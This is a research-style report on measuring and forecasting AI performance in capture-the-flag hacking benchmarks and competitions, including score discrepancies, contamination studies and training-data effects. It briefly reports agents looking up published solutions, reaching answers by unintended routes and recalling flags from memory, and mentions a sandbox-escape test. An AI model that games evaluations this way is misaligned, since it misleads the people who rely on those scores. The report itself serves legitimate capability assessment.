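A broken task looks like a very hard one, because no model solves it. Evaluators can tell the two apart by running the reference solution and checking whether it produces the flag. In InterCode-CTF, Turtayev and colleagues found one task whose answer depended on a website's metadata, which had since changed, and another that required the flag in the wrong format. Such faults lower the highest possible score, and a forecaster who doesn't know about them may expect a model to reach 100% on a test where the maximum is 95%.

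Attempts cut short by a cap on turns or tool calls end at exactly the limit, often in the middle of useful work. InterCode's agents frequently found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. A cap on turns can also produce a flat stretch in a graph of score against tokens that looks like the limit of the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues warn against interpreting such plateaus without knowing which other limits applied. Short time limits on individual commands have a similar effect, since some attacks need minutes of computation. Palisade's agent solved three fewer tasks with a ten-second limit than with a five-minute one.

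Refusals are easy to find in transcripts because the model explains why it won't continue. They matter more for hacking than for most subjects, since developers train models not to help with attacks. Anthropic monitored its tests of Claude Opus 4.5 for refusals and saw no sign that they lowered the model's performance. It also tests versions of its models without the safety training. Scores from these versions measure what a model can do, but the released model may refuse to do the same things for a member of the public, so a forecast should specify which version it is about.

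Web searches raise scores when agents look up solutions, which the US government's CAISI found them doing on Cybench. The score alone doesn't reveal this cheating, but a transcript may show a search for the challenge's name, a visit to a page of solutions, or a correct flag without the work that should lead to it. Testers can then repeat the attempt without internet access to see whether the agent can solve the challenge itself. Marking the attempt as a failure is quicker but may be too harsh. Anthropic did this on BrowseComp, a test of web research rather than a CTF benchmark. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, better detection found nine more cases in which the model had reached the answer by an unintended route, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%.

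Excluding tasks changes the denominator of the solve rate. Some published Cybench results cover all 40 tasks, while others cover 39, 38, 37 or 35, usually because the tester could not get the rest to run. These omissions are unlikely to be random, since a challenge with several servers is harder to set up and, quite possibly, harder to solve. For example, Anthropic first reported 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 tasks, and hugobowne's notes record a later figure of 0.89 on 35. Those scores equal about 32.0 and 31.2 solved tasks. If the 35 were all among the original 39, the four missing tasks had contributed less than one solve between them, and leaving them out could account for the whole rise.

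### Why trackers disagree about the best score

Websites that track AI progress report very different figures for the best Cybench score of 2025. TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense* page ranks Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, at 55%. The AI Digest survey resolved its question at 82%.

Most of this gap comes from comparing different models. TakeOverBench copies its figures from Cybench's official leaderboard and, by its own counter, had gone six months without an update. Its list stops at Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November and reported an average pass@1 of 0.82. AI Digest gives the same figure, so it probably took it from Anthropic. That would also explain why 82% does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 40.

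If so, the referee may have resolved the survey question with a lower score than models could have achieved under its rules. The rules allowed up to ten attempts per task, and pass@10 can't be lower than pass@1 on the same tasks. The question was about the best score, but the referee could use only published scores.

Even for one model, the published scores differ:

| Source | Model | Score | Attempts | Tasks |
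|---|---|---|---|---|
| TakeOverBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | Not given | 40 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 1, averaged | 39 |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 10 | 37 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 1, averaged | 39 |
| hugobowne's notes | Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 1, averaged over 30 | 35 |

The gap between 55% and 60% is about two tasks, which luck or small differences in the scaffold could produce. The jump to 76.5% comes mainly from allowing ten attempts. A forecaster who took 76.5% as the score for September and 82% as the score for November would think progress between the two models was slow, when the pass@1 score rose by 22 points.

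Older models show the same problem. HAL lists OpenAI's o1-preview at 20% and TakeOverBench lists it at 10%, a difference of four tasks, and most of HAL's entries are based on a single run. Stanford's AIMS Lab gives the same model 22%, but it awards partial credit for the smaller questions within each task, so an agent can score without finding any flags. The official Cybench leaderboard has separate columns for tasks solved without hints, tasks solved with hints and smaller questions answered, so anyone copying a figure has to check which column it came from.

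Some trackers cover too few models to show a trend. LLM Stats lists only two, Claude Mythos Preview at 100% and Grok-4.1 Thinking at 39%. A chart of those two scores would show a sudden jump in 2026 but miss the steady rise during 2025.

Disagreement about the starting score can distort a forecast as much as disagreement about the final score. Epoch AI gives 35% as the best Cybench score when the AI Digest survey took place, around the end of 2024. TakeOverBench lists no score above 18% for any model released before 2025. A forecaster who expected the score to double in a year would have predicted 70% using Epoch AI's figure and 36% using TakeOverBench's.

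## How many challenges AI systems solve now

By April 2026, Anthropic had a language model that solved every Cybench task in its tests, on every attempt. Results vary much more in live competitions, where AI systems have solved every challenge at some events and none at others. Forecasts about benchmarks and live events therefore need different starting points, each with a date and a note of how much people helped the AI system.

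### Cybench from 2024 to 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models when they published the benchmark in August 2024. Yan reports in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best without hints, solving seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%), followed by GPT-4o with five (12.5%). Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team longer than 11 minutes. The slowest task in the set had taken people about 25 hours.

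| Date | System | Solved | Tasks run |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 40 |
| End of 2024 | Best score at the time | 35% | Not given |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 39 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 39 |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 37 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 37 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 35 |
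| By August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 92.9% | 40 |

The figure for the end of 2024 comes from Epoch AI, and the later ones come from the developers' own tests. Their set-ups differ, so a gap of a few points between two companies' models means little. Anthropic's scores are easier to compare with one another. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put three models side by side: 60% for Sonnet 4.5, 79% for Opus 4.5 and 93% for Opus 4.6. It released all three within five months. (Opus 4.5 has 79% here rather than 82%, presumably because Anthropic ran 37 tasks instead of 39.)

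In February 2026, Opus 4.6 became the first Claude model to pass 90%. It solved each of the 37 tasks at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Sonnet 4.6 reached 90% in the same month, although Anthropic did not class it as a frontier model.

In April Anthropic reported in a system card that Mythos Preview had solved all 35 tasks it attempted in each of ten tries. Anthropic also disclosed there that its earlier grading had marked some correct submissions as wrong. According to hugobowne's notes, the corrected scores on those 35 tasks were 89% for Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Opus 4.6. Since Opus 4.6 also scored 100%, the apparent rise from 93% to 100% between February and April came from the new grading and the smaller set of tasks.

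The correction also casts some doubt on the AI Digest question, which the organisers settled at 82%. Opus 4.5 solved the equivalent of 29.2 out of 37 tasks on the February figures and 31.2 out of 35 on the corrected ones. Removing tasks can't add solves, so if the 35 all belong to the earlier 37, regrading or new runs must have added about two. If the same fault affected the November test, the 82% was about five points too low. A score of 87% would have fallen between two of the answers on Manifold.

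Meta's result covers all 40 tasks in the benchmark. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* gives scores of 92.9% with one attempt at each task and 97.0% with ten, according to Shapira (2026) in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, an article for the software company Jamf. This result may be as good as Anthropic's 100%, because a model that solved 35 tasks and failed the other five would score 87.5%. At 97.0%, about one task remains unsolved after ten attempts.

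Meta's agent typically used about 20,000 output tokens to solve a task, but the hardest tasks it solved took between 240,000 and 360,000. Its score was still improving as the token limit approached a million per attempt.

Anthropic and Meta still publish Cybench scores, but neither now relies on them to measure progress. Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" and said it was considering whether to report any CTF benchmarks for future models. It prefers CyberGym, which tests models on known vulnerabilities in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Meta uses Cybench as a screening test before more realistic ones. Forecasters may therefore have no published Cybench scores for 2027.

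### Test sets that still separate models

Anthropic's own collection of CTF challenges was harder than Cybench, at least in February. It combines the Cybench tasks with challenges that outside experts helped design and that Anthropic intended to be much harder than public ones. Given 30 attempts at each challenge, Opus 4.6 solved all 13 web challenges, all six in reverse engineering and all five involving a network of several machines. It solved 16 of the 18 cryptography challenges and five of the seven in binary exploitation.

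Since the model had solved every Cybench task that Anthropic ran, the four challenges it failed must be privately made ones. Sonnet 4.6 solved the same number of challenges as that model in every category. Anthropic grades these challenges by how long one expert would need to solve them, with "hard" meaning more than four hours. It describes its time estimates as very rough. By April, Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's CTF-style tests.

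Outside testers also tried an early version of Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to link several exploits across different machines. The model completed an attack on a simulated corporate network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. That network had no active defenders, so completing the attack is closer to solving a very long CTF challenge than to breaking into a well-guarded company. The model failed on a range that simulated industrial equipment, and in another test it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

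In 2026, models scored lower on NYU CTF Bench, the set of 200 university-level challenges, than on Cybench, even though Cybench draws on professional competitions. According to Shapira, the April study *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* ran ten models in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most challenges, 118 (59%). Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 52%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 13.5%.

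Part of the difference comes from the mix of categories. Binary exploitation was consistently the hardest category in the study, and NYU CTF Bench has 39 such challenges, while Cybench has two. The study also used one generic prompt and the same limits for every model, and small changes to the set-up affected results considerably. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 42.5% in an ordinary version of Linux and 52% with Kali's security tools. The 59% is therefore a lower bound on what Opus 4.5 could do with a scaffold designed for it.

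Agents score even lower on new challenges. Shapira also reports on CTFusion, a project that connected agents to five live competitions. Three models in two scaffolds averaged 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% on the live challenges. The drop shows that a benchmark score is a poor guide to how the same agent will do in a live competition. It doesn't measure how much the models had memorised, because the live events may have been harder.

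### Agents in the live events of 2025

Palisade Research, which achieved the 95% score on InterCode-CTF, used live events to avoid the problem of weak scaffolds. It compared agents that several outside developers had built and entered, an approach it calls crowdsourced elicitation. In March 2025, it ran the AI vs. Humans competition with Hack The Box, a security training platform. It also tracked the same agents in Hack The Box's much larger Cyber Apocalypse competition. Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions that year, including AI vs. Humans.

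| Event in 2025 | System | Solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF | Claude | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans | CAI, the best of seven agents | 19 of 20 | 20th of 403 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | 20 of 62 | 859th of more than 8,000 |
| PlaidCTF | Claude | None | Not given |
| DEF CON qualifier | Claude | None | Not given |
| Airbnb's invitation-only event | Claude | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

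At AI vs. Humans, four of the seven agents in Palisade's study solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Only about 14% of the human teams solved the challenge that all four missed. The event suited agents because its challenges were mainly cryptography and reverse engineering, which they could work on locally with files and scripts. At Cyber Apocalypse, which had a wider range of challenges, CAI solved less than a third of them and the other agents solved between two and five each.

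An AI system's percentile rank depends on which teams are counted. At AI vs. Humans, CAI's 20th place was in the top 5% of registered teams, but many teams register and never play. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, it was in the top 13%. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI was in about the top 10% of registered teams and the top 21% of teams that solved at least one challenge. The agents beat most of their human opponents, as The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports, but they did not beat the best ones.

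Claude was fast when it could solve a challenge at all. At AI vs. Humans, an Anthropic researcher started it 32 minutes late and then left it to work alone. Anthropic calculates that it would have kept level with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes if it had started on time. At the Airbnb event, it solved 13 challenges in the first hour and climbed to fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

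Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, but neither did about 70% of the teams that entered. All of these AI results come from models released well before Opus 4.5 and show how agents performed in the first half of 2025. A model that now solves every Cybench task might do much better at the same events.

### NeuroGrid, November 2025

In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event run by Hack The Box, human-only teams and teams with AI agents competed on the same 36 challenges, which covered nine subject areas and four levels of difficulty. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI teams registered. Hack The Box analysed the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge.

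The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69, based on rates that Shapira gives as 27% and 16%. Part of the overall gap arises because 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. People who connect an agent to a competition may also be more committed than the average player in a free competition, so the overall ratio probably overstates what the agents contributed.

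The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. There were about eight times as many human-only teams, which weakens this as evidence that humans are better. If AI assistance made no difference and every team was equally likely to finish first, a human-only team would have come first about 89% of the time (958 ÷ 1,078). The three challenges that none of the 120 AI teams solved are better evidence, since at least one human team solved them.

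On the easiest challenges, the AI teams' solve rate was more than double that of the human-only teams. Their advantage was greatest at medium difficulty and shrank again on the hardest challenges. This is consistent with agents reliably doing work that many players find tedious or slow, but starting to fail at about the difficulty where experts begin to outperform other players. Because the figures are for teams, they can't show exactly what difficulty an agent could reach alone.

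The advantage varied by a factor of about three across subject areas. It was largest in secure coding and blockchain and smallest in coding and reverse engineering, where the leading AI and human-only teams were nearly level. Help Net Security describes the areas with the largest advantage as structured and those with the smallest as creative. Another possible explanation is that many human players are already good programmers, since a ratio of solve rates can be small when both groups do well.

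The leading AI teams worked three to four times faster than the leading human-only teams. Among all teams that solved at least one challenge, though, the AI teams were slightly slower. Shapira attributes some of this to less skilled players who followed an agent into repetitive loops, while stronger players noticed when an agent was stuck and redirected it.

People supervised the AI teams throughout. The agents accessed the competition platform through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside software, but a human could watch and intervene. 0ca restarted agents, and other teams may have intervened more. NeuroGrid's 32 out of 36 is therefore a result for people and agents working together, and it can't be used to settle a question about autonomous systems.

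### The 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

Hack The Box's next large set of results comes from the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, where teams could mix people and agents as they liked. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports 93 designated agent accounts across 54 teams, of which 46 were active. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had at least one agent, as did 33 of the top 100, so about one in five of the teams ranked 26th to 100th had one (16 of 75).

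The number of teams that solved every challenge also rose, from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The median solve came 26.1 hours into the event in 2024 and 13.8 hours into the event in 2026. The data don't establish whether agents caused these changes.

Strong teams may adopt new tools earlier. A team that finishes tenth with an agent, and would have done so without one, still adds to the count of successful teams with agents. Hack The Box also changed the size of the event's board and the mix of challenges, and different teams entered with different preparation. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better". It lists better preparation, reusable tools, familiarity with the platform and deeper specialist knowledge as other possible reasons for the faster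 solves.

Agents' accounts, 2.7% of those registered, submitted only 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points. These figures could understate the agents' role, because a player can take a solution from a model and submit the flag under their own name. To measure the effect of agents, an organiser would have to assign agents to teams at random, or at least compare the same teams with and without agents on equally difficult challenges.

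ITPro's article also presents NeuroGrid's 3.2 and 1.69 ratios and its scores of 36 and 32 as if they came from the 2026 event. A forecaster who treated them as a new measurement would count the same evidence twice.

### RAND's retest

A retest by RAND, a US research organisation, gives a clearer comparison over time because it used the same challenges as an earlier RAND study. That study gave novices and technically trained users eight hours to work on a set of CTF challenges, and some could use the best chatbots of August 2025. Access to the chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

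*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on those challenges, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every one in less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and helped only by dealing with frozen processes.

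The later study used newer models and replaced a chatbot, whose suggestions a person had to carry out, with an agent that could run its own commands. The results don't show how much each change contributed, and a model may do worse with a person who struggles to use its advice than it would alone. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on a different model's progress on a target, which saved time and money.

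Even so, the retest shows how quickly a baseline can go out of date. A forecaster who used the human study as evidence of what AI made possible in 2025 would have rated the harder challenges nearly unsolvable for a novice, but by April 2026 anyone who could install Claude Code could solve them.

### First place and the top events of 2026

Automated systems competed at hacking long before language models could. In August 2016, seven of them competed without human operators in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in Las Vegas. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It found flaws, exploited them and repaired its own software, but only on a simplified operating system that DARPA had built for such experiments. A modern AI agent can attempt almost any category of challenge because it can read the description and choose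 its own tools.

AI agents took first place at an ordinary CTF event, BSidesSF, in 2026. Veria Labs reported that its system solved all 52 challenges, and the team placed first of 688 in the official standings, ahead of 15 others that also solved every challenge. The system runs several models on each challenge at the same time, each in its own container, and shares useful discoveries between them. This can be expensive, and the result does not show that one model could solve all the challenges in one run.

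In August, a team of people using AI agents also won the Car Hacking Village contest, a specialist side event at DEF CON separate from the main CTF. According to ThreatCluster's *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition* (2026), AUTOCRYPT's team competed against 83 others and solved every challenge within 25 hours of the 50-hour event, using several agents to look for vulnerabilities. The article summarises a press release from AUTOCRYPT, which has an interest in crediting its own product.

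The most prestigious events offer less evidence. Carnegie Mellon's human team won the main DEF CON final in 2025, its fourth straight victory there (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight, Record Ninth Overall DEF CON*). The Japanese team BunkyoWesterns won the open division of the Codegate final in Seoul in July 2026. The Korea Times (2026) reports that an autonomous "AI Hacker" took part as a special guest, looking for vulnerabilities and fixing them at the same time, but gives no score for it. Wins by human teams don't show that AI contributed little, since the members may have used models themselves.

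Defending a network against live attackers has been harder for agents than solving separate puzzles. In the 2026 collegiate cyber defence competition, Anthropic entered up to 32 agents against ten teams of eight students. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the agents finished seventh of 11 teams, with little help from Anthropic's staff. Two of the professional attackers concentrated on the automated team and used agents of their own, so it faced somewhat different opposition from the students. Claude came sixth of nine in a regional round the year before, when it did not have to protect some of the equipment that the students did.

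### Three levels of achievement

The table separates what AI systems have done largely by themselves from what they have done with human help or unusually large budgets. Being in the last group doesn't prove that current models would fail, especially where the only known attempt was in 2025.

| Level | Target | Evidence and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | Nearly all usable high-school challenges in InterCode-CTF | 81 of 85, with five attempts at each, in 2024 |
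| Reached | Nearly all of Cybench in one attempt | Mythos Preview solved 35 of 35 tasks; Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 92.9% on all 40 |
| Reached | Challenges that had defeated novices with chatbots | Each solved in under an hour; people only dealt with frozen processes |
| With human help or a large budget | The hardest Cybench tasks that Muse Spark 1.1 solved | Typically 240,000 to 360,000 output tokens |
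| With human help or a large budget | Most of the NeuroGrid board | 32 of 36 by the best AI team, with people supervising |
| With human help or a large budget | A complete board and first place at BSidesSF | Several models raced on each challenge |
| With human help or a large budget | A complete board at the Car Hacking Village | A human team with several agents |
| Not yet shown | A complete NeuroGrid board | No AI team solved three of the 36 challenges |
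| Not yet shown | A strong result by an agent alone at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier | Claude solved nothing at either in 2025 |
| Not yet shown | First place for an autonomous agent in the DEF CON or Codegate final | Human teams won in 2025 and 2026 respectively |
| Not yet shown | First place in a collegiate defence contest | Anthropic's agents came seventh of 11 in 2026 |

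## How training data on each type of vulnerability affects success

The best models of 2026 solve nearly all of Cybench, but AI systems still fail on some challenges at live events. One possible reason is that models succeed mainly on the types of vulnerability their training data covers. A forecaster who believes this would predict results separately for each type instead of extrapolating from one overall score. In experiments, models do better with material on similar challenges, but they also do better with improved tools and practice, and the experiments seldom separate these effects.

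### Three kinds of exposure

A model's training data may include a challenge itself, others like it, or only the theory behind it. If the data included the published solution to the keystream challenge from picoCTF, the model could repeat the steps or even the flag, which is contamination. If the data included other challenges in which a server reused a keystream, the model would be able to recognize the flaw and attack it. The amount of such material is the model's class coverage. If the data included only the rule that a one-time pad should never be used twice, the model would have to work out the attack itself.

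| What the model has seen | What to expect on a new challenge | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge and its solution | No benefit, so scores drop on challenges newer than the training data | Compare old and new challenges of equal difficulty, or rewrite old ones |
| Other challenges of the same class | High success on familiar classes, whatever the challenge's date | Compare classes that have many public solutions with classes that have few, or leave a class out of training |
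| Only the theory | Success depends on reasoning, tools and token budget | Improve the tools or the budget without adding knowledge |

Rewriting an old challenge can help show whether a model relied on having seen the original in training, but not whether it relied on training examples of the same type of vulnerability. A model that solves the rewritten version did not need the original text, but it may have recognised the type of vulnerability or reasoned from theory. To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers have to compare results across types of vulnerability or train a model without data on one type.

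### How often models remember the challenge

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared how agents did on 180 old challenges from NYU CTF Bench, dating from 2017 to 2023, and at five live online events in 2025. The three models' training data ended at cut-off dates between April 2024 and early 2025, so it could include solutions to the old challenges but almost certainly not to the live ones. Each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt. All three models solved a larger share of the old challenges, by factors of 2.2 to 2.4. GPT-4.1 solved 16.9% of the old ones and 7.1% of the live ones.

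Contamination is only one possible cause of that gap. CTFtime's ratings suggest that the old and new events were about equally hard, but each rating covers a whole event and is a weak guide to the difficulty of individual challenges. The live events may also have had more challenges from unfamiliar classes. A better test would compare challenges from successive years of one competition, on either side of the cut-off, matched by how many human teams solved them.

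Lee and colleagues also reran the old challenges after telling the agents not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". Across two models, solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers see this as a sign of contamination. But an instruction can't erase what a model learned in training, and this one may also have led agents to avoid using ordinary security knowledge. The drop is also only about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of attempts are independent.

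Transcripts show more directly how agents get flags. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* traces how six recent models found 1,056 flags on 240 public challenges. Only 17 of the flags (1.6%) came from memory or from looking up a solution, and human reviewers attributed nine of those to memory. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it needed, said the challenge was well known, and produced the flag anyway. Far more flags, 151, were exposed where the agent could read them without an attack.

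The figure of 17 is a minimum for contamination, because an agent that remembers a published solution and carries it out counts as having solved the challenge, since its transcript shows a real attack. Outright recall of flags seems rare, but these figures don't measure how many attacks the models remembered.

#### Rewritten challenges

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) changed the code of 16 Python challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF, without changing what the programs did. All were easy enough for 2025 models to solve reliably. They made 23 altered versions of each challenge and ran nine models in 13 configurations, with five runs per version and a limit of 200,000 tokens per run.

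| Change to the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Useless loops added | 88.5% |
| Useless loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| The same additions, plus new names | 55.7% |
| Names changed, text encrypted and code compressed by a disguising tool | 28.4% |

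Giving the code new names changed results by less than one point, which suggests that models did not rely on recognising familiar code. The larger drops on other versions are weak evidence of memorisation, because 97.9% of all failures came from hitting the token limit and only 1.1% from submitting wrong flags. On the versions with several additions, agents nearly doubled their use of tools, mostly to search long files for the relevant lines. In one failed attempt on a compressed file, DeepSeek V3.2 identified what it had to do but made a syntax error in its script and used most of its token allowance before correcting it.

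The drop therefore came more from the rewritten challenges taking longer to solve than from the models losing remembered solutions they depended on. Repeating the study with a much larger budget would show how much of the drop remains. The study also provides little evidence about harder challenges, where a remembered solution would help more.

### The coverage argument

Even if models rarely remember a particular challenge, they may depend on having seen many like it. The argument for forecasting by class runs as follows:

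1. Most challenges reuse known vulnerability classes.
2. Public solutions document those classes heavily.
3. Models do well on heavily documented classes.
4. So models will master challenges class by class, with rare and new classes last.

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid et al., 2026) makes a version of this argument. The University of Warwick researchers, some of them experienced competitors, surveyed three categories in July 2026.

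| Category | Reliably automated | Still difficult for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Well-known attacks on standard ciphers; common programming mistakes | Advanced problems involving lattices or elliptic curves; attacks that require new mathematics |
| Web | Common injection flaws, access-control errors and badly configured login tokens | Flaws in the logic of one particular application; attacks that depend on timing; heavily disguised browser code |
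| Binary exploitation | Most standard memory errors; attacks on browsers | The hardest attacks on operating-system kernels; obscure targets with little public research |

The researchers based the table on what they saw at events in the 2025–26 season, their own play, published benchmarks and three interviews. "Reliably automated" means that they saw agents solve such challenges in competition, and the table isn't based on success rates. The table is useful as a list of classes to test, but it can't show that documentation caused the pattern.

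#### Do most challenges reuse known classes?

Macaulay and colleagues report, without giving counts, that easy and medium cryptography challenges are based on well-known attacks and that standard memory errors are the most common binary exploitation challenges. The share of challenges that use standard techniques is probably higher at beginners' competitions, where organizers have reason to teach them, than at top events, where organizers have reason to avoid them.

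The answer also depends on how broad the classes are. Almost every cryptography challenge belongs to a known class if "mistakes in using a cipher" counts as one, but almost every challenge is new if those in a class must share every step of the attack. A useful definition between these extremes puts two challenges in the same class if a person who had solved one would know how to begin the other and recognise its main step.

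#### Are those classes well documented?

There is plenty of public training material. *Cyber-Zero*, a training project at Amazon, collected 6,188 usable solutions to 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gathered more than 10,000 solutions, but only 1,084 met its standards for length and context and contained no images.

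Public solutions cover individual challenges less completely. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, tried to match 8,361 public solutions to a set of 658 challenges and found at least one for only 150 (23%), though their matching may have missed some solutions. This doesn't refute the premise, because a challenge without a public solution can still belong to a class with hundreds. Testing the premise would require counting solutions per class, and none of these totals are broken down that way.

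#### Do models do better where there is more documentation?

Ji and colleagues tested whether models had learned the techniques in public solutions. GPT-4 extracted facts from the 1,084 solutions. Each fact described a situation, a way to exploit it and an example. GPT-4 then turned the facts into 1,996 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers removed the options to make an open-ended version of each. A different model filtered out errors.

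GPT-4o answered 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-4 Turbo did best on the open-ended questions, with 51.9%. Five undergraduate CTF players answered a sample of the questions and scored 63.3% on the multiple-choice ones and 32.7% on the open-ended ones. The models often recognised the right technique but could not produce it unprompted. This matters for forecasting because a model can have plenty of training data on a class of vulnerability and still fail to apply what it learned.

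The results by category don't fit well with the premise that models do better on types of vulnerability with more training data. GPT-4o scored 88.6% on cryptography, which supplied 638 questions, and 89.8% on reverse engineering, which supplied 128. When solving challenges from the CTF-Dojo set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 14.7% of the 163 binary exploitation challenges and 61.9% of the 21 web challenges. However, the number of challenges in one archive is a crude measure of how well documented a category is, and the binary exploitation challenges may have been much harder.

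Studies disagree about which categories models handle best. Macaulay and colleagues describe cryptography and forensics as strong areas for models. Lee and colleagues found that their three older models struggled with both, especially forensics. Those models did better at reverse engineering, which is one of the areas where AI teams had the smallest advantage at NeuroGrid. Categories are too broad for the coverage argument, since each contains both common and rare classes of vulnerability.

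#### Will rare classes fall last?

Rare vulnerability classes tend to be difficult for people too, so it is hard to tell whether models fail on them because the training data contains few examples or because the vulnerabilities are harder to exploit. Both explanations fit Ji and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o correctly answered nearly 80% of open-ended questions from the easiest challenges and about 45% of those from the hardest.

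The most informative vulnerability classes are those that are difficult for people but well documented. Browser attacks are among the hardest challenges for human players, so models should be weak at them if difficulty alone mattered. Macaulay and colleagues instead report that models are unexpectedly strong at them, which they attribute to the large body of public research produced by heavy investment in browser security. This is the survey's best evidence that coverage in training data affects success, though it comes from players' impressions.

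A forecaster could test the argument on challenges published after a model's cut-off. People would first assign each challenge to a class, without seeing the model's results, and count the earlier public solutions in that class. The data could then go into a simple model:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × log(1 + w) − c × log(t),

where p is the chance that the AI system solves the challenge, w is the number of earlier solutions in its class, and t is the first solve time. If b is clearly above zero, documentation helps at a given level of human difficulty. If b is near zero, class coverage adds little that first solve time doesn't already predict.

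### What happens when models get more material

Ji and colleagues also tested whether supplying the knowledge raises the score. Their system, CTFAgent, looks up techniques in a database made from public solutions. When the agent reads a challenge's code, the software finds similar vulnerable code in the database and returns the two closest explanations. When the agent proposes an attack, the software looks for advice on carrying it out. CTFAgent also has better tools than earlier scaffolds, including one for interacting continuously with a remote server.

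The researchers then removed each part in turn, using GPT-4 Turbo and one attempt at each challenge.

| System | InterCode-CTF, of 100 | NYU CTF Bench, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| CTFAgent | 73 | 18 |
| Without retrieved knowledge | 59 | 13 |
| Without the improved tools | 61 | 8 |
| Earlier scaffold | 39 | 8 |

Without retrieval, CTFAgent solved 14 fewer high-school challenges. Most of the drop was in reverse engineering (from 19 to 13) and cryptography (from 11 to 6). It identified the weakness in 76 challenges, compared with 82 with retrieval, so the retrieved knowledge helped more with carrying out attacks than with spotting weaknesses. On the university-level challenges, it solved five fewer without retrieval, which could be due to chance, and removing the tools reduced the number of solves more.

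This supports the coverage argument only if the database contained no solutions to the test challenges. Otherwise the agent could have looked up the answers, which would be closer to contamination. picoCTF 2024 was a cleaner test because its challenges were new. CTFAgent solved 19 of the 46 challenges and an earlier scaffold from New York University solved 12, but the two also had different tools.

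Zhuo and colleagues gave agents solutions to the challenges they were attempting, with the flags removed. The average number of solves across six models rose from 168 to 217 out of 658 challenges. Solutions were available for only 150 challenges. If the whole gain came from those, the solutions turned about a third of them from failures into successes. The result shows that missing knowledge was one of the things holding the models back, though it doesn't measure how well training data covered each type of vulnerability.

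#### Training on other challenges

In two experiments, an Amazon team trained a model on some challenges and tested it on others. For *CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo and colleagues collected 486 successful attempts by two larger models at 274 challenges. They removed challenges that also appeared in the test sets. For *Cyber-Zero*, the team simulated attempts without using working challenges. One model played a competitor, and another read a public solution and imitated the computer's responses. The team kept 9,464 attempts that reached the right flag and excluded every competition that the test sets drew on.

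| Training of Qwen3-32B, an open model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All 323 usable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
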